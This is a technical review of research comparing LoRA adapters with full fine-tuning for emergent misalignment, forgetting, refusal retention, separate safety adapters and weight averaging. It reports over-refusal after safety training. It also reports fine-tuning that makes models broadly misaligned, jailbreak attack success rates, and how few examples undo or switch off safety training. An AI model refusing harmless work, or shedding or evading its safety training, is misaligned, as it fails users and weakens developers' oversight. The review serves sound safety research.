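Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. They trained one version with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and another by full fine-tuning, and trained controls on secure answers to the same requests. They then asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

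The instruct model (already trained to follow instructions) gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time after LoRA and 0.34% after full fine-tuning, over four training runs and 3,200 answers per method. The controls did so at most 0.2% of the time. The base model, which had no instruction training, showed the same pattern at lower rates, with 1.84% after LoRA and 0.06% after full fine-tuning.

The tenfold difference is an average over runs that varied a lot. The four LoRA runs on the instruct model gave 5.12%, 5.50%, 2.88% and 0.12%, and the last was no higher than its control. No full fine-tuning run exceeded 0.75%.

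### What differed besides the method

Both methods started from the same weights and used the same data, prompt template, batch size and number of training steps. The training software and hardware differed, as did the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights (0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning). To check whether this mattered, Drake and Eberstadt trained the adapter again with the full fine-tuning script and its learning rate. The adapter gave misaligned answers 3.50% of the time, compared with 0.12% for full fine-tuning with the same random seed, so these differences do not explain the result.

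A more serious complication is that the fully fine-tuned model answered 702 of 800 questions with code in one run, and the scoring does not count code as misaligned. Only 87 answers were coherent prose. Full fine-tuning at LoRA's lower learning rate left 429 coherent prose answers, of which seven, or 1.6%, were misaligned, compared with 6.1% for LoRA. LoRA's rate is about four times as high by this count, though the comparison rests on a single run of each method. Full fine-tuning now also shows the effect, since its control gave only one misaligned answer.

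### A shortcut through an existing persona

Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference by a "persona" direction in the model's activations. They calculate it much as Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction:

P = mean(activations on misaligned answers) − mean(activations on aligned answers)

The direction has some causal effect. When the researchers took it from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining, 2.83% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction of the same size.

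In their account, training on insecure code rewards any change that makes such code more likely. A low-rank update has limited capacity to learn the narrow task, and strengthening a persona the model already contains is an easy way to get part of the result. That persona also affects answers about everything else, so the misbehaviour is broad. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding directly, so it doesn't need to strengthen the persona.

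Several measurements fit this account. Training on insecure code with LoRA changed the weights along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Pushing the activations towards the persona reduced the error on insecure code at the start of training, but had almost no effect after full fine-tuning. Raising the adapter's rank also reduced the share of misaligned answers, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

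Other results complicate this account. At a lower learning rate, the order of the ranks reversed. The rank-1 adapter learned nothing and gave no misaligned answers, while 5.1% of the rank-64 adapter's answers were misaligned. So misalignment depends on both rank and how far training has gone. Pushing the model towards the persona also reduced the error on secure code, though by less. When the researchers built a second persona direction without using any fine-tuned model, LoRA's weight changes did not concentrate along it.

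The advantage of full fine-tuning also depended on the data. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison with health answers that openly recommended harmful treatment. The table gives the percentage of the instruct model's answers that were misaligned, with one training run per entry.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75 | 0.12 |
| Harmful medical advice | 25.1 | 22.1 |
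| Good medical advice | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Full fine-tuning on the medical data produced nearly as much broad misalignment as LoRA. The proposed reason is that harmful advice in plain prose is already close to general misbehaviour, so a model that learns to give it also becomes broadly misaligned under either method. The explicitness of the harm cannot fully explain the result, because full fine-tuning on reckless extreme sports advice produced only 6.4% misaligned answers, even though that advice scored higher for explicit harm than the medical advice.

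These results suggest different precautions for different data. For insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt tried inoculation, a method from Tan and colleagues. They added text to each training prompt saying that the flawed code was requested as a security exercise, and misaligned answers from the LoRA model fell from about 5% to zero in all three runs. However, a developer can only do this after noticing that the code is insecure. For the medical data, they tried steering the model away from the persona during full fine-tuning, but misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. They think training compensated for the steering by strengthening the persona further.

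It is also unclear how far the result on insecure code extends beyond this model. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time after LoRA training at any rank. Domingues and colleagues trained adapters with the same rank and learning rate on eight other models. After training on insecure code, those models' average rate of misaligned answers to the same eight questions rounded to 0.00. On their own benchmark of 3,202 test items, discriminatory answers still increased after the same training, so eight questions can miss a real change. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any of 13 datasets, possibly because the adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning.

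### The evidence that LoRA forgets less

Research on forgetting mostly favours adapters. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either LoRA adapters or full fine-tuning. LoRA consistently preserved more of the model's existing abilities, including language understanding and common-sense reasoning, but it often learned less of the new subject, which could have been the reason. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation on RoBERTa-base, a small language model. Both methods reached the same accuracy on the new tasks, but LoRA still lost less of the model's ability to predict its original training text.

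Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, compared the methods by training Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in sequence: classifying what a customer wants, answering questions from help articles, summarising conversations and responding as a chatbot. In the table, the first figure for each method is the score of a model trained on that task alone, and the second is the score after the whole sequence. The intent classification score is the percentage of exactly correct labels, and the other scores measure word overlap with a reference answer.

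| Task, in order of training | Original model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classification | 89.7 | 99.5 → 25.9 | 97.8 → 78.6 |
| Question answering | 49.0 | 39.6 → 21.0 | 45.8 → 30.9 |
| Summarisation | 38.2 | 53.0 → 48.4 | 53.5 → 47.4 |
| Chatbot responses | 29.4 | 42.3 → 42.4 | 37.8 → 39.6 |

LoRA kept far more of the first task than full fine-tuning did, but both methods left the model worse at intent classification than it was before any of this training. Some of the loss may be due to format, since a correct answer in the wrong form scores zero.

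When Laskar and colleagues reversed the task order, the losses moved to other tasks. Under full fine-tuning, intent classification, now last, scored 98.9, while chatbot responses, now first, fell to 27.4. In a second experiment, on Qwen3.5-9B with tasks based on business calls, the first task in the reversed order ended at 53.0 with LoRA and 39.0 with full fine-tuning. In both orders, scores fell most on the earliest tasks. Safety training normally comes before all the added skills, so by analogy its effects would be highly vulnerable to this loss, but the study measured only skills.

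LoRA sometimes forgets more than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before the next task. LoRA forgot the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank they tried, and the lowest ranks did worst.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trace the forgetting to "intruder dimensions". Any weight matrix can be broken down into singular vectors, which are directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the existing directions, while LoRA tends to add strong new ones that resemble none of the originals, and every adapter folded into the weights adds more. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, shrinking the strongest new direction in each matrix to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. The researchers conclude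 that developers should keep many adapters separate instead of combining them.

Their result is the opposite of Laskar and colleagues', and the two experiments differ too much to show why. RoBERTa is far smaller than the Qwen models, and Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained its final classification layer before each test, so they measured what the model retained internally more than how it would have answered. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) offers one possible explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model. In that model, LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning only while the network's units have not specialised in the first task. Once they have, LoRA reuses them and forgets as much as full fine-tuning.

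### Forgetting and spreading are different failures

Adapters can preserve old skills better and still produce more emergent misalignment, because these are different effects of training. A model forgets when new training disturbs the weights an old ability depends on, and a more limited update will often disturb them less. In emergent misalignment, the model learns something new that spreads beyond the task that taught it. Limiting the update does not prevent this spread. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it can encourage it, because a general change in character may be easier to fit into a small update than a specific skill.

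The researchers measured the two kinds of change separately in the same models. They took the difference in activations between the base and instruct models to represent everything that training after pretraining had changed. Fine-tuning on code, whether secure or insecure, moved the instruct model back towards the base model by about 60 units with LoRA and 120 with full fine-tuning. The model moved towards the persona only with LoRA on insecure code. Full fine-tuning therefore reversed more of the earlier training but caused less broad misalignment. The reversal includes harmless changes such as the loss of the chat format, and the researchers did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

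### Refusal after the same harmless training

Refusal might survive better under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, as other behaviours learned before fine-tuning tend to. A short literature search found no study that measured refusal under both methods after a sequence of harmless tasks.

*SC-LoRA* (Luo, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) has the closest comparison, though it covers only one task. It trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations and then tested it on 330 harmful questions. The judge gave the worst of five grades to 4 of the original model's answers, 8 after LoRA and 18 after full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same learning rate and reached similar summarisation scores. This favours LoRA, but the numbers are small and come from one run.

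In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues used mathematics data in which 1% of the examples were harmful, and they varied LoRA's learning rate.

| Method | Learning rate | Worst-grade answers (%) | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 23.9 | 41.5 |
| LoRA | 0.00002 | 1.2 | 31.7 |
| LoRA | 0.00005 | 23.6 | 37.7 |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 41.5 | 41.9 |

At the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, LoRA appears to do no damage, since it scored 1.2%, the same as the original model. But it also learned much less mathematics. At the learning rate where it learned as much, it gave far more harmful answers than full fine-tuning did. A developer who needs the skill would train until the model has it, so for data like these the comparison at equal skill is more useful, and it favours full fine-tuning.

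Luo and colleagues also tried other ways of setting up an adapter before training, all at rank 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002. Their own method, SC-LoRA, chooses the directions in which the adapter starts. It looks for a set of directions S that gives a high value of

(1 − β) · (size of task outputs along S) − β · (size of safety outputs along S)

where the safety outputs are a layer's outputs on 256 harmful questions paired with refusals. A high β steers the adapter away from directions that matter for refusing. With β = 0.9, the model gave 1.2% worst-grade answers and scored 45.3 in mathematics, better than full fine-tuning on both counts. CorDA, set up to favour the directions most important to the new task, gave 67.3% worst-grade answers with a mathematics score of 43.8.

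Two adapters of the same rank trained on the same data can thus differ more from each other than ordinary LoRA differs from full fine-tuning. Low rank alone does not make an update safe, and the directions in which the adapter changes the model seem to matter more than its rank. SC-LoRA sets those directions only at the start of training, and Luo and colleagues warn that its protection may weaken with more training steps or harder tasks. They did not test it on a sequence of tasks.

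## Safety training kept in an adapter of its own

In the experiments so far, the base model held the safety behaviour and the adapter held a new skill. A developer can instead start with a model that already has the skill and put the safety training in an adapter. The safety training could then damage the skill.

Training a model to reason through problems in writing before it answers often weakens its refusals, so developers usually add safety training afterwards. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that this later training made models worse at reasoning, and called the loss the "safety tax".

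### Refusal training for reasoning models

In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested whether an adapter avoids this problem. They used Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. They trained one copy of each model by full fine-tuning for five passes through the data, and another with a rank-1 LoRA adapter for ten. The adapter changed only the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

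The safety score was the share of answers that a judge model classified as safe, across 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test. The reasoning tests covered competition mathematics (AIME), science (GPQA) and programming (HumanEval+ and MBPP+).

Full fine-tuning made the models safe but clearly worse at reasoning. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the best LoRA adapters were about three percentage points less safe than full fine-tuning but beat the original model on all the reasoning tests. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the best adapters were about as safe as full fine-tuning and scored slightly below the original model on every reasoning test. The researchers saved and tested the model after every training pass, and LoRA had more chances to score well because it ran for ten passes and full fine-tuning ran for five.

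Some of the measured loss in reasoning came from over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman point out that the fully fine-tuned model often refused programming questions unless the test setup started the answer for it. Every training example ended in a refusal, so the training didn't teach the model when to answer.

### Rank and overlap as explanations

The researchers base their explanation on Arditi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends largely on a single direction. If so, a model needs only a small change to learn to refuse. Full fine-tuning changed far more. In most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the update's stable rank (roughly, the number of directions in which a matrix acts strongly) was about 40 to 100. The extra changes don't help the model refuse and can damage its reasoning.

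Xue and Mirzasoleiman also derived a bound for a simplified linear model. Suppose the new task needs an update of rank r₀ and the adapter has rank r, at least as large. Then, apart from a term that becomes negligible,

loss on the old skill ≤ C · (r − r₀) / d

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and d is the stable rank of the weights behind the old skill. If refusal needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4, the bound is about 19% of C when d is 15.5, and 2.5% when d is 118.5. An adapter should therefore do little harm when the old skill is spread over many directions, as reasoning plausibly is.

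The bound assumes that the two tasks use separate input directions, but that separation is part of what needs explaining. In the same linear model, full fine-tuning continues until it has erased the old skill entirely, whereas real safety training stops much earlier.

The experiments only partly support the role of rank. Reasoning scores on the 14-billion-parameter model did fall as the adapter's rank rose. But safety also fell between rank 4 and rank 64, and was higher again under full fine-tuning, which the bound doesn't predict. The researchers suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to train. The scaling may also have contributed, because they multiplied BA by 16/r, which is 16 at rank 1 and 0.25 at rank 64. This could have weakened the high-rank adapters' effect on safety, but it would not explain their lower reasoning scores.

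Overlap is the weaker explanation. For original weights W and an update ΔW, one of the researchers' measures was

‖WᵀΔW‖ / (‖W‖ · ‖ΔW‖)

which is small when the update writes to different directions than the original weights do. LoRA had less overlap than full fine-tuning in most parts of the model, though sometimes only slightly less. If overlap were the main cause of the damage, reducing it further should have helped. A penalty on overlap during training brought no consistent gain. Removing the overlapping part afterwards and enlarging the rest improved the balance on AIME, GPQA and one programming test, but made it slightly worse on the other.

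### Refusal training for ordinary chat models

The theory suggests that LoRA should protect simpler skills less well. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried LoRA on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, it no longer balanced safety and usefulness well. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got a different result with larger chat models. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, they trained four of these models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a refusal), each paired with a safe answer. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data and with full fine-tuning on that data plus 12,000 general examples.

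The table gives results for three of the models. The ASR is measured on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts that the researchers did not train on. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, MATH-500 tests mathematics, and MT-Bench grades conversation from 1 to 10.

| Model and training | ASR (%) | MMLU | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 7.65 |
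| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 6.64 |
| Full, mixture | 16.25 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 7.43 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 6.06 |
| Full, mixture | 15.30 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 7.10 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 7.31 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 6.55 |
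| Full, safety data only | 0.00 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 3.08 |
| Full, mixture | 29.35 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 5.83 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.15 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 6.20 |

With safety data alone, full fine-tuning blocked jailbreaks more reliably than LoRA on every model. But Llama's MMLU score fell to 9.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. Mou and colleagues read its outputs and found that it often refused harmless requests. Adding general examples raised the score again, which suggests that the model still had the knowledge.

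Full fine-tuning on the mixture is the fairer comparison because a developer would be unlikely to release the other version. LoRA had a lower attack success rate and a better MT-Bench score on all four models, including a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Its MMLU score was one or two points lower on two models and ten points lower on Llama.

The choice is closer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. With safety data only, full DPO cut the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B to 15.95%, compared with 29.40% for LoRA. Full DPO lowered the mathematics score by about five points and barely lowered scores on the other general tests. For a public chatbot, the added safety could justify that loss.

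The learning rate probably doesn't explain LoRA's advantage. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and it may have been too high for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues found that high rates make models forget badly during full fine-tuning, so they chose a rate fifty times lower, but they still saw large losses.

LoRA does not always preserve skills this well. *CLEAR* (2026), a paper on adjustable safety adapters, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same safety data. Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics fell from 75.1% to 66.3% after full fine-tuning and to 66.7% with a LoRA adapter that was always on. A small Gemma model also lost about eight points with either method. The adapter caused less over-refusal on Llama, at 6.4% on XSTest compared with 10.8% after full fine-tuning, but the original model refused only 2.8%. The studies differ in their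 data and in where they placed the adapters, and none of them establishes why their results disagree.

Mou and colleagues' explanation is that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly at right angles to the one the model already uses. They compared the eight input directions on which the original weights act most strongly with the eight on which the update acts most strongly. The largest cosine similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This shows that LoRA avoided the model's strongest directions, but not that it avoided everything the model uses, because the original matrix also acts on thousands of weaker directions. Even randomly chosen directions would be nearly perpendicular in a space that large.

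### What "plug-and-play" means

Mou and colleagues call the adapter a "plug-and-play" safety patch, but they did not test moving it from one model to another. They tested updating it as a developer might when new attacks appear, by dividing the 15 kinds of jailbreak in their training data into three groups and training on one group after another. Llama's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, 5.75% and finally 1.5%, while MMLU stayed within a point of its starting score. Full DPO ended at 8.65% ASR and lost almost ten points on MMLU, but it differed from the adapter method in training objective as well as in the size of the update.

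The training recipe worked on four models, but the researchers used each adapter only on the model they had trained it for. An adapter fits only matrices of the right dimensions, so one made for Qwen2.5-7B won't fit Llama-3.1-8B. It would fit another fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model, but the experiments don't show whether it would still produce refusals there.

### Safety with adjustable strength

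A LoRA safety adapter that is always on also affects mathematics questions and recipes. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, describe a module that runs beside the model instead. It reads the model's internal states and computes its own logits for the next token, but it never changes those states. The system then combines the two sets of logits:

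probabilities = softmax(λ · logits of the model + (1 − λ) · logits of the module)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. At λ = 1 the original model answers alone, and at λ = 0 the module's logits alone decide. The developer can change λ at any time without retraining and without running the large model twice.

The strength can also depend on the prompt. A second module is trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe from the same internal states. The system sets λ to 1 for safe prompts and to a lower value, which the developer chooses, for unsafe ones.

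Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. The module was either a small network running in parallel with the model or a copy of the model's last two layers, which they then trained for safety. In the table, StrongREJECT scores measure harmfulness, so lower is better, and JailbreakBench scores are the percentage of safe answers.

| Version | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | MT-Bench | MMLU |
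|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 0.58 | 15 | 7.07 | 51.2 |
| LoRA, always on | 0.04 | 66 | 6.37 | 46.0 |
| Copied layers, flagged prompts only | 0.11 | 55 | 7.07 | 50.2 |
| Small network, flagged prompts only | 0.04 | 74 | 6.89 | 48.7 |

Both modules preserved more of the model's general ability than LoRA did. The small network appears safer, but its low harmfulness score may partly reflect poor text. When it was on for every prompt, conversation quality dropped quickly once λ went below 0.4, and the table uses λ = 0. StrongREJECT gives any useless answer a low harmfulness score, whether it is a clear refusal or poor text. The copied layers produced much better text, so their more modest result is easier to trust.

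*CLEAR* uses a different method to adjust a LoRA adapter's strength. A small gate network computes a number g between 0 and 1 from the prompt, and the model uses the weights W + g·BA. On Llama-3-8B, this cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 32.3% to 0.5% and kept the mathematics score at 73.5%, nearly seven points above the always-on adapter.

Both designs depend on recognising a harmful prompt. In Krishna and colleagues' system, a harmful prompt that the classifier misses goes to the original Zephyr, which gave safe answers only 15% of the time on JailbreakBench. The gate in *CLEAR* worked less well on small models. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it assigned the higher g to the harmful one 96% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but only 78% on a half-billion-parameter version. The gate also sets g before the answer begins and keeps it fixed, so it can't react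 if the answer becomes harmful halfway through. Mistaking harmless prompts for harmful ones causes over-refusal, which on Gemma was 9.6% with the gate and 4.4% with the adapter always on.

### A safety adapter beside a skill adapter

A developer with separate safety and medical adapters would want to switch on both. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, tried a version of this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the weights

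W + (1 − s) · ΔW(task) + s · ΔW(safety)

The task adapter was trained on 30 examples that taught the model to obey the user in everything, not on a real skill. With that adapter alone, 44.2% of the model's answers to harmful requests were maximally harmful. Raising s to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 reduced this to 44.0%, 40.0% and 32.9%. At 0.4 it dropped to 2.0%, but the model also began refusing harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Because the threshold is so sharp, a setting that works for one task adapter may fail for another. Raising s also weakens the task adapter, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from the safety adapter.

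Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, combined a safety adapter with adapters for language understanding, mathematics and code. Ordinary LoRA adapters interfered with one another when added together. LoRI reduces this interference by fixing the matrix A at random values and, in its sparse version, training only a tenth of the entries of B. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so the adapters hardly overlap. The researchers still warn that merging in a safety adapter may not be enough where safety requirements are strict.

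The LoRI paper recommends training an adapter on safety first, then training a copy of it on each skill. With ordinary LoRA, the second step erased much of the adapter's safety training. With LoRI, the safety training survived because different tasks mostly changed different entries of the adapter's B matrix. But each skill adapter then contains its own copy of the safety training, so a developer who discovers a new kind of attack has to retrain all of them. This gives up the main advantage of a separate safety adapter.

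Testing a safety adapter alone cannot show whether it will work alongside other adapters. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) notes that two versions of a skill adapter can behave identically alone but differ once the developer trains a connection between adapters. The paper's method lets a new skill use the inputs that older skills respond to, but not change those skills' outputs. The same rule might protect a safety adapter, though the paper is about skills.

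Krishna and colleagues' modules have a similar problem. A LoRA skill adapter changes internal states throughout the model, and both the safety module and the classifier read those states. Adding a medical adapter would therefore give both of them inputs unlike those they were trained on. The researchers combined at most two modules, both for safety.

### Who can switch it off

Keeping safety training in a separate adapter lets a developer respond to a new attack by retraining that adapter, and return to the previous version if the new one makes the model refuse too much. It also lets anyone who controls the weights run the model without the adapter.

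Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, trained a network that generates a safety adapter for any chosen set of policies, such as privacy or misinformation, because rules may differ with a user's age or country. Training a separate model for every combination of eight policies would take 256 models. With all policies on, the generated adapter raised the share of safe answers from 80.0% to 97.6% on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Switching a policy off generally made the model less safe in that category. The drop was smaller for physical violence because the base model already refused many such requests.

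For models with public weights, a removable safety adapter makes deliberate misuse only slightly easier, since Gudipudi and colleagues needed just 30 examples to undo much of Llama 2's built-in safety training. Accidents may matter more, because a company that hosts several skill adapters could load one without the safety adapter, leaving users with only whatever safety behaviour the base model has. That is a good reason to keep some safety training in the base model even when most of it is in an adapter.

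## Averaging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from

A developer may notice the loss of refusals only after fine-tuning has finished. If the aligned model is still available, the cheapest repair is to average the two sets of weights:

θ(merged) = (1 − a) · θ(aligned) + a · θ(fine-tuned)

The formula gives the aligned model at a = 0 and the fine-tuned model at a = 1. The developer needs no further training or safety examples and only has to test a few values of a. For a LoRA adapter, the formula reduces to W + a·BA, so averaging is the same as running an isolated adapter at reduced strength.

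Halving an update does not have to halve its effects. Suppose alignment training left the model near a minimum of its safety loss, where small movements cost little, and fine-tuning ended near a minimum of the task loss. If both losses are quadratic along the line between the two models, then

share of the safety damage that remains = a²

share of the skill gain that remains = 1 − (1 − a)²

At a = 0.5, the merged model keeps 75% of the new skill and 25% of the damage. At a = 0.7, it keeps 91% of the skill and 49% of the damage.

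Real models follow this sketch loosely at best. If fine-tuning moved the weights a long way, some averages of the two models may do neither job well. The ASR can also change suddenly, because it counts whole answers, and these can switch abruptly between harmful and safe. In the adapter mixture of Gudipudi and colleagues, nearly all of the harmful answers disappeared between one setting and the next. Averaging works if refusals return at a value of a where the skill is still present, and for some skills there may be no such value. The aligned model's own safety also roughly limits how safe the average can be. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with half of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so averaging with it is unlikely to produce a safe model.

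Some evidence suggests that harmless fine-tuning leaves much of the safety training in place, which would make it easier to recover. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", with no change to the weights, cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. The paper concludes that the model still recognises harmful requests but has lost the connection from recognition to refusal. The recovery from ten examples is stronger evidence for this than the apology test, since any fluent model tends to continue an apology as a refusal.

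### Averaging without safety data

Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested plain averaging on three aligned models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model separately on step-by-step reasoning, doctor-patient conversations, code and calls to software tools, using rank-8 LoRA adapters and three random seeds. They tried values of *a* from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best task score on validation data, without considering safety.

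The table shows the aligned, fine-tuned and averaged models, in that order. Reasoning and code scores are percentages of problems solved. Medical and tool scores measure similarity to a reference answer and are multiplied by 100 here. ASR is measured on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests.

| Model and task | Task score | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning | 61.3 → 67.8 → 69.2 | 1.2 → 12.4 → 6.4 |
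| Llama, medical | 52.4 → 57.1 → 57.4 | 1.2 → 38.9 → 4.1 |
| Llama, code | 71.6 → 74.2 → 75.3 | 1.2 → 11.7 → 4.3 |
| Llama, tools | 89.8 → 89.9 → 92.7 | 1.2 → 3.5 → 2.4 |
| Gemma, reasoning | 29.0 → 39.2 → 40.1 | 0.0 → 0.5 → 0.0 |
| Gemma, medical | 51.5 → 52.5 → 52.4 | 0.0 → 1.9 → 1.2 |
| Gemma, code | 52.0 → 52.6 → 53.0 | 0.0 → 5.8 → 3.0 |
| Gemma, tools | 72.8 → 88.0 → 87.9 | 0.0 → 0.1 → 0.2 |
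| Qwen, reasoning | 24.2 → 65.9 → 67.0 | 9.1 → 17.9 → 12.3 |
| Qwen, medical | 52.7 → 57.5 → 57.2 | 9.1 → 12.4 → 11.1 |
| Qwen, code | 85.9 → 88.1 → 89.4 | 9.1 → 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen, tools | 93.6 → 93.7 → 94.9 | 9.1 → 8.1 → 9.4 |

Averaging lowered the ASR in ten of the twelve cases and raised the task score in nine. The task score never fell by more than 0.3 points. The higher task scores suggest that fine-tuning had overshot and that a smaller version of the same update worked better. But averaging usually didn't fully restore alignment. Llama's reasoning model still complied with five times as many requests as the aligned model had.

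On the medical task, Farn and colleagues also tried two other ways of combining Llama with its fine-tuned version, and both did far worse on safety. DARE left the ASR at 23.4%. SLERP, which moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, left it at 24.3%. The merging rule itself is an unlikely cause, because DARE followed by averaging gives the same weights as plain averaging in expectation. More likely, a higher value of a scored best on the validation data for these two methods. DARE's medical score was only 0.2 points better than that of plain averaging, while its ASR was 19 points higher. A developer who chooses a by task score alone may therefore lose most of the repair and gain almost no skill. Also testing on a small set of harmful requests would be enough to avoid this.

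Fine-tuning had also made Llama worse at following precise instructions about format and length, and averaging brought it back close to its original level. The aligned Llama had complied with some harmful requests in only three of HEx-PHI's eleven categories (malware, political campaigning and privacy violations), while the fine-tuned versions complied with some in all eleven. Averaging reduced compliance in most categories but left it unchanged in a few.

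Farn and colleagues compared averaging with two weak alternatives, dropout and weight decay. Both are standard techniques against overfitting, and on Llama's reasoning task both left a higher ASR than ordinary fine-tuning did. The researchers did not compare averaging with replay. They fine-tuned only on harmless data, tested only with plain harmful requests, used models of up to 9 billion parameters, and did not measure over-refusal.

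### SafeMERGE: averaging only some layers

Plain averaging weakens the update everywhere, including in layers where it did no harm to safety. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, try to repair only the layers that need it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on the new skill, starting from the aligned model.
2. Train a second adapter on safety data, also from the aligned model. The researchers tried between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest result.
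3. For each layer, project the skill update and compute its cosine similarity with the projection, exactly as Safe LoRA does.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace the skill update with α · ΔW(skill) + (1 − α) · ΔW(safety). Otherwise leave it alone.

When a layer fails the test, Safe LoRA keeps only its projected part. SafeMERGE instead mixes in an update trained to make the model refuse harmful requests, so unlike plain averaging, it needs safety data.

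For Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the table gives the skill score followed by the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests. SafeInstruct mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, and RESTA adds a safety vector to the whole fine-tuned model.

| Method | Llama, maths | Llama, medicine | Qwen, maths | Qwen, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7 / 5.0 | 55.2 / 5.0 | 58.4 / 18.2 | 73.6 / 18.2 |
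| Fine-tuned | 27.4 / 27.8 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 79.6 / 26.0 |
| SafeInstruct | 26.0 / 7.5 | 71.2 / 12.2 | 72.7 / 13.7 | 80.0 / 12.5 |
| RESTA | 24.9 / 7.5 | 57.1 / 5.8 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 75.8 / 18.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 26.2 / 10.2 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 82.8 / 19.5 |
| SafeMERGE | 27.0 / 7.5 | 72.2 / 8.1 | 72.9 / 8.2 | 80.3 / 8.5 |

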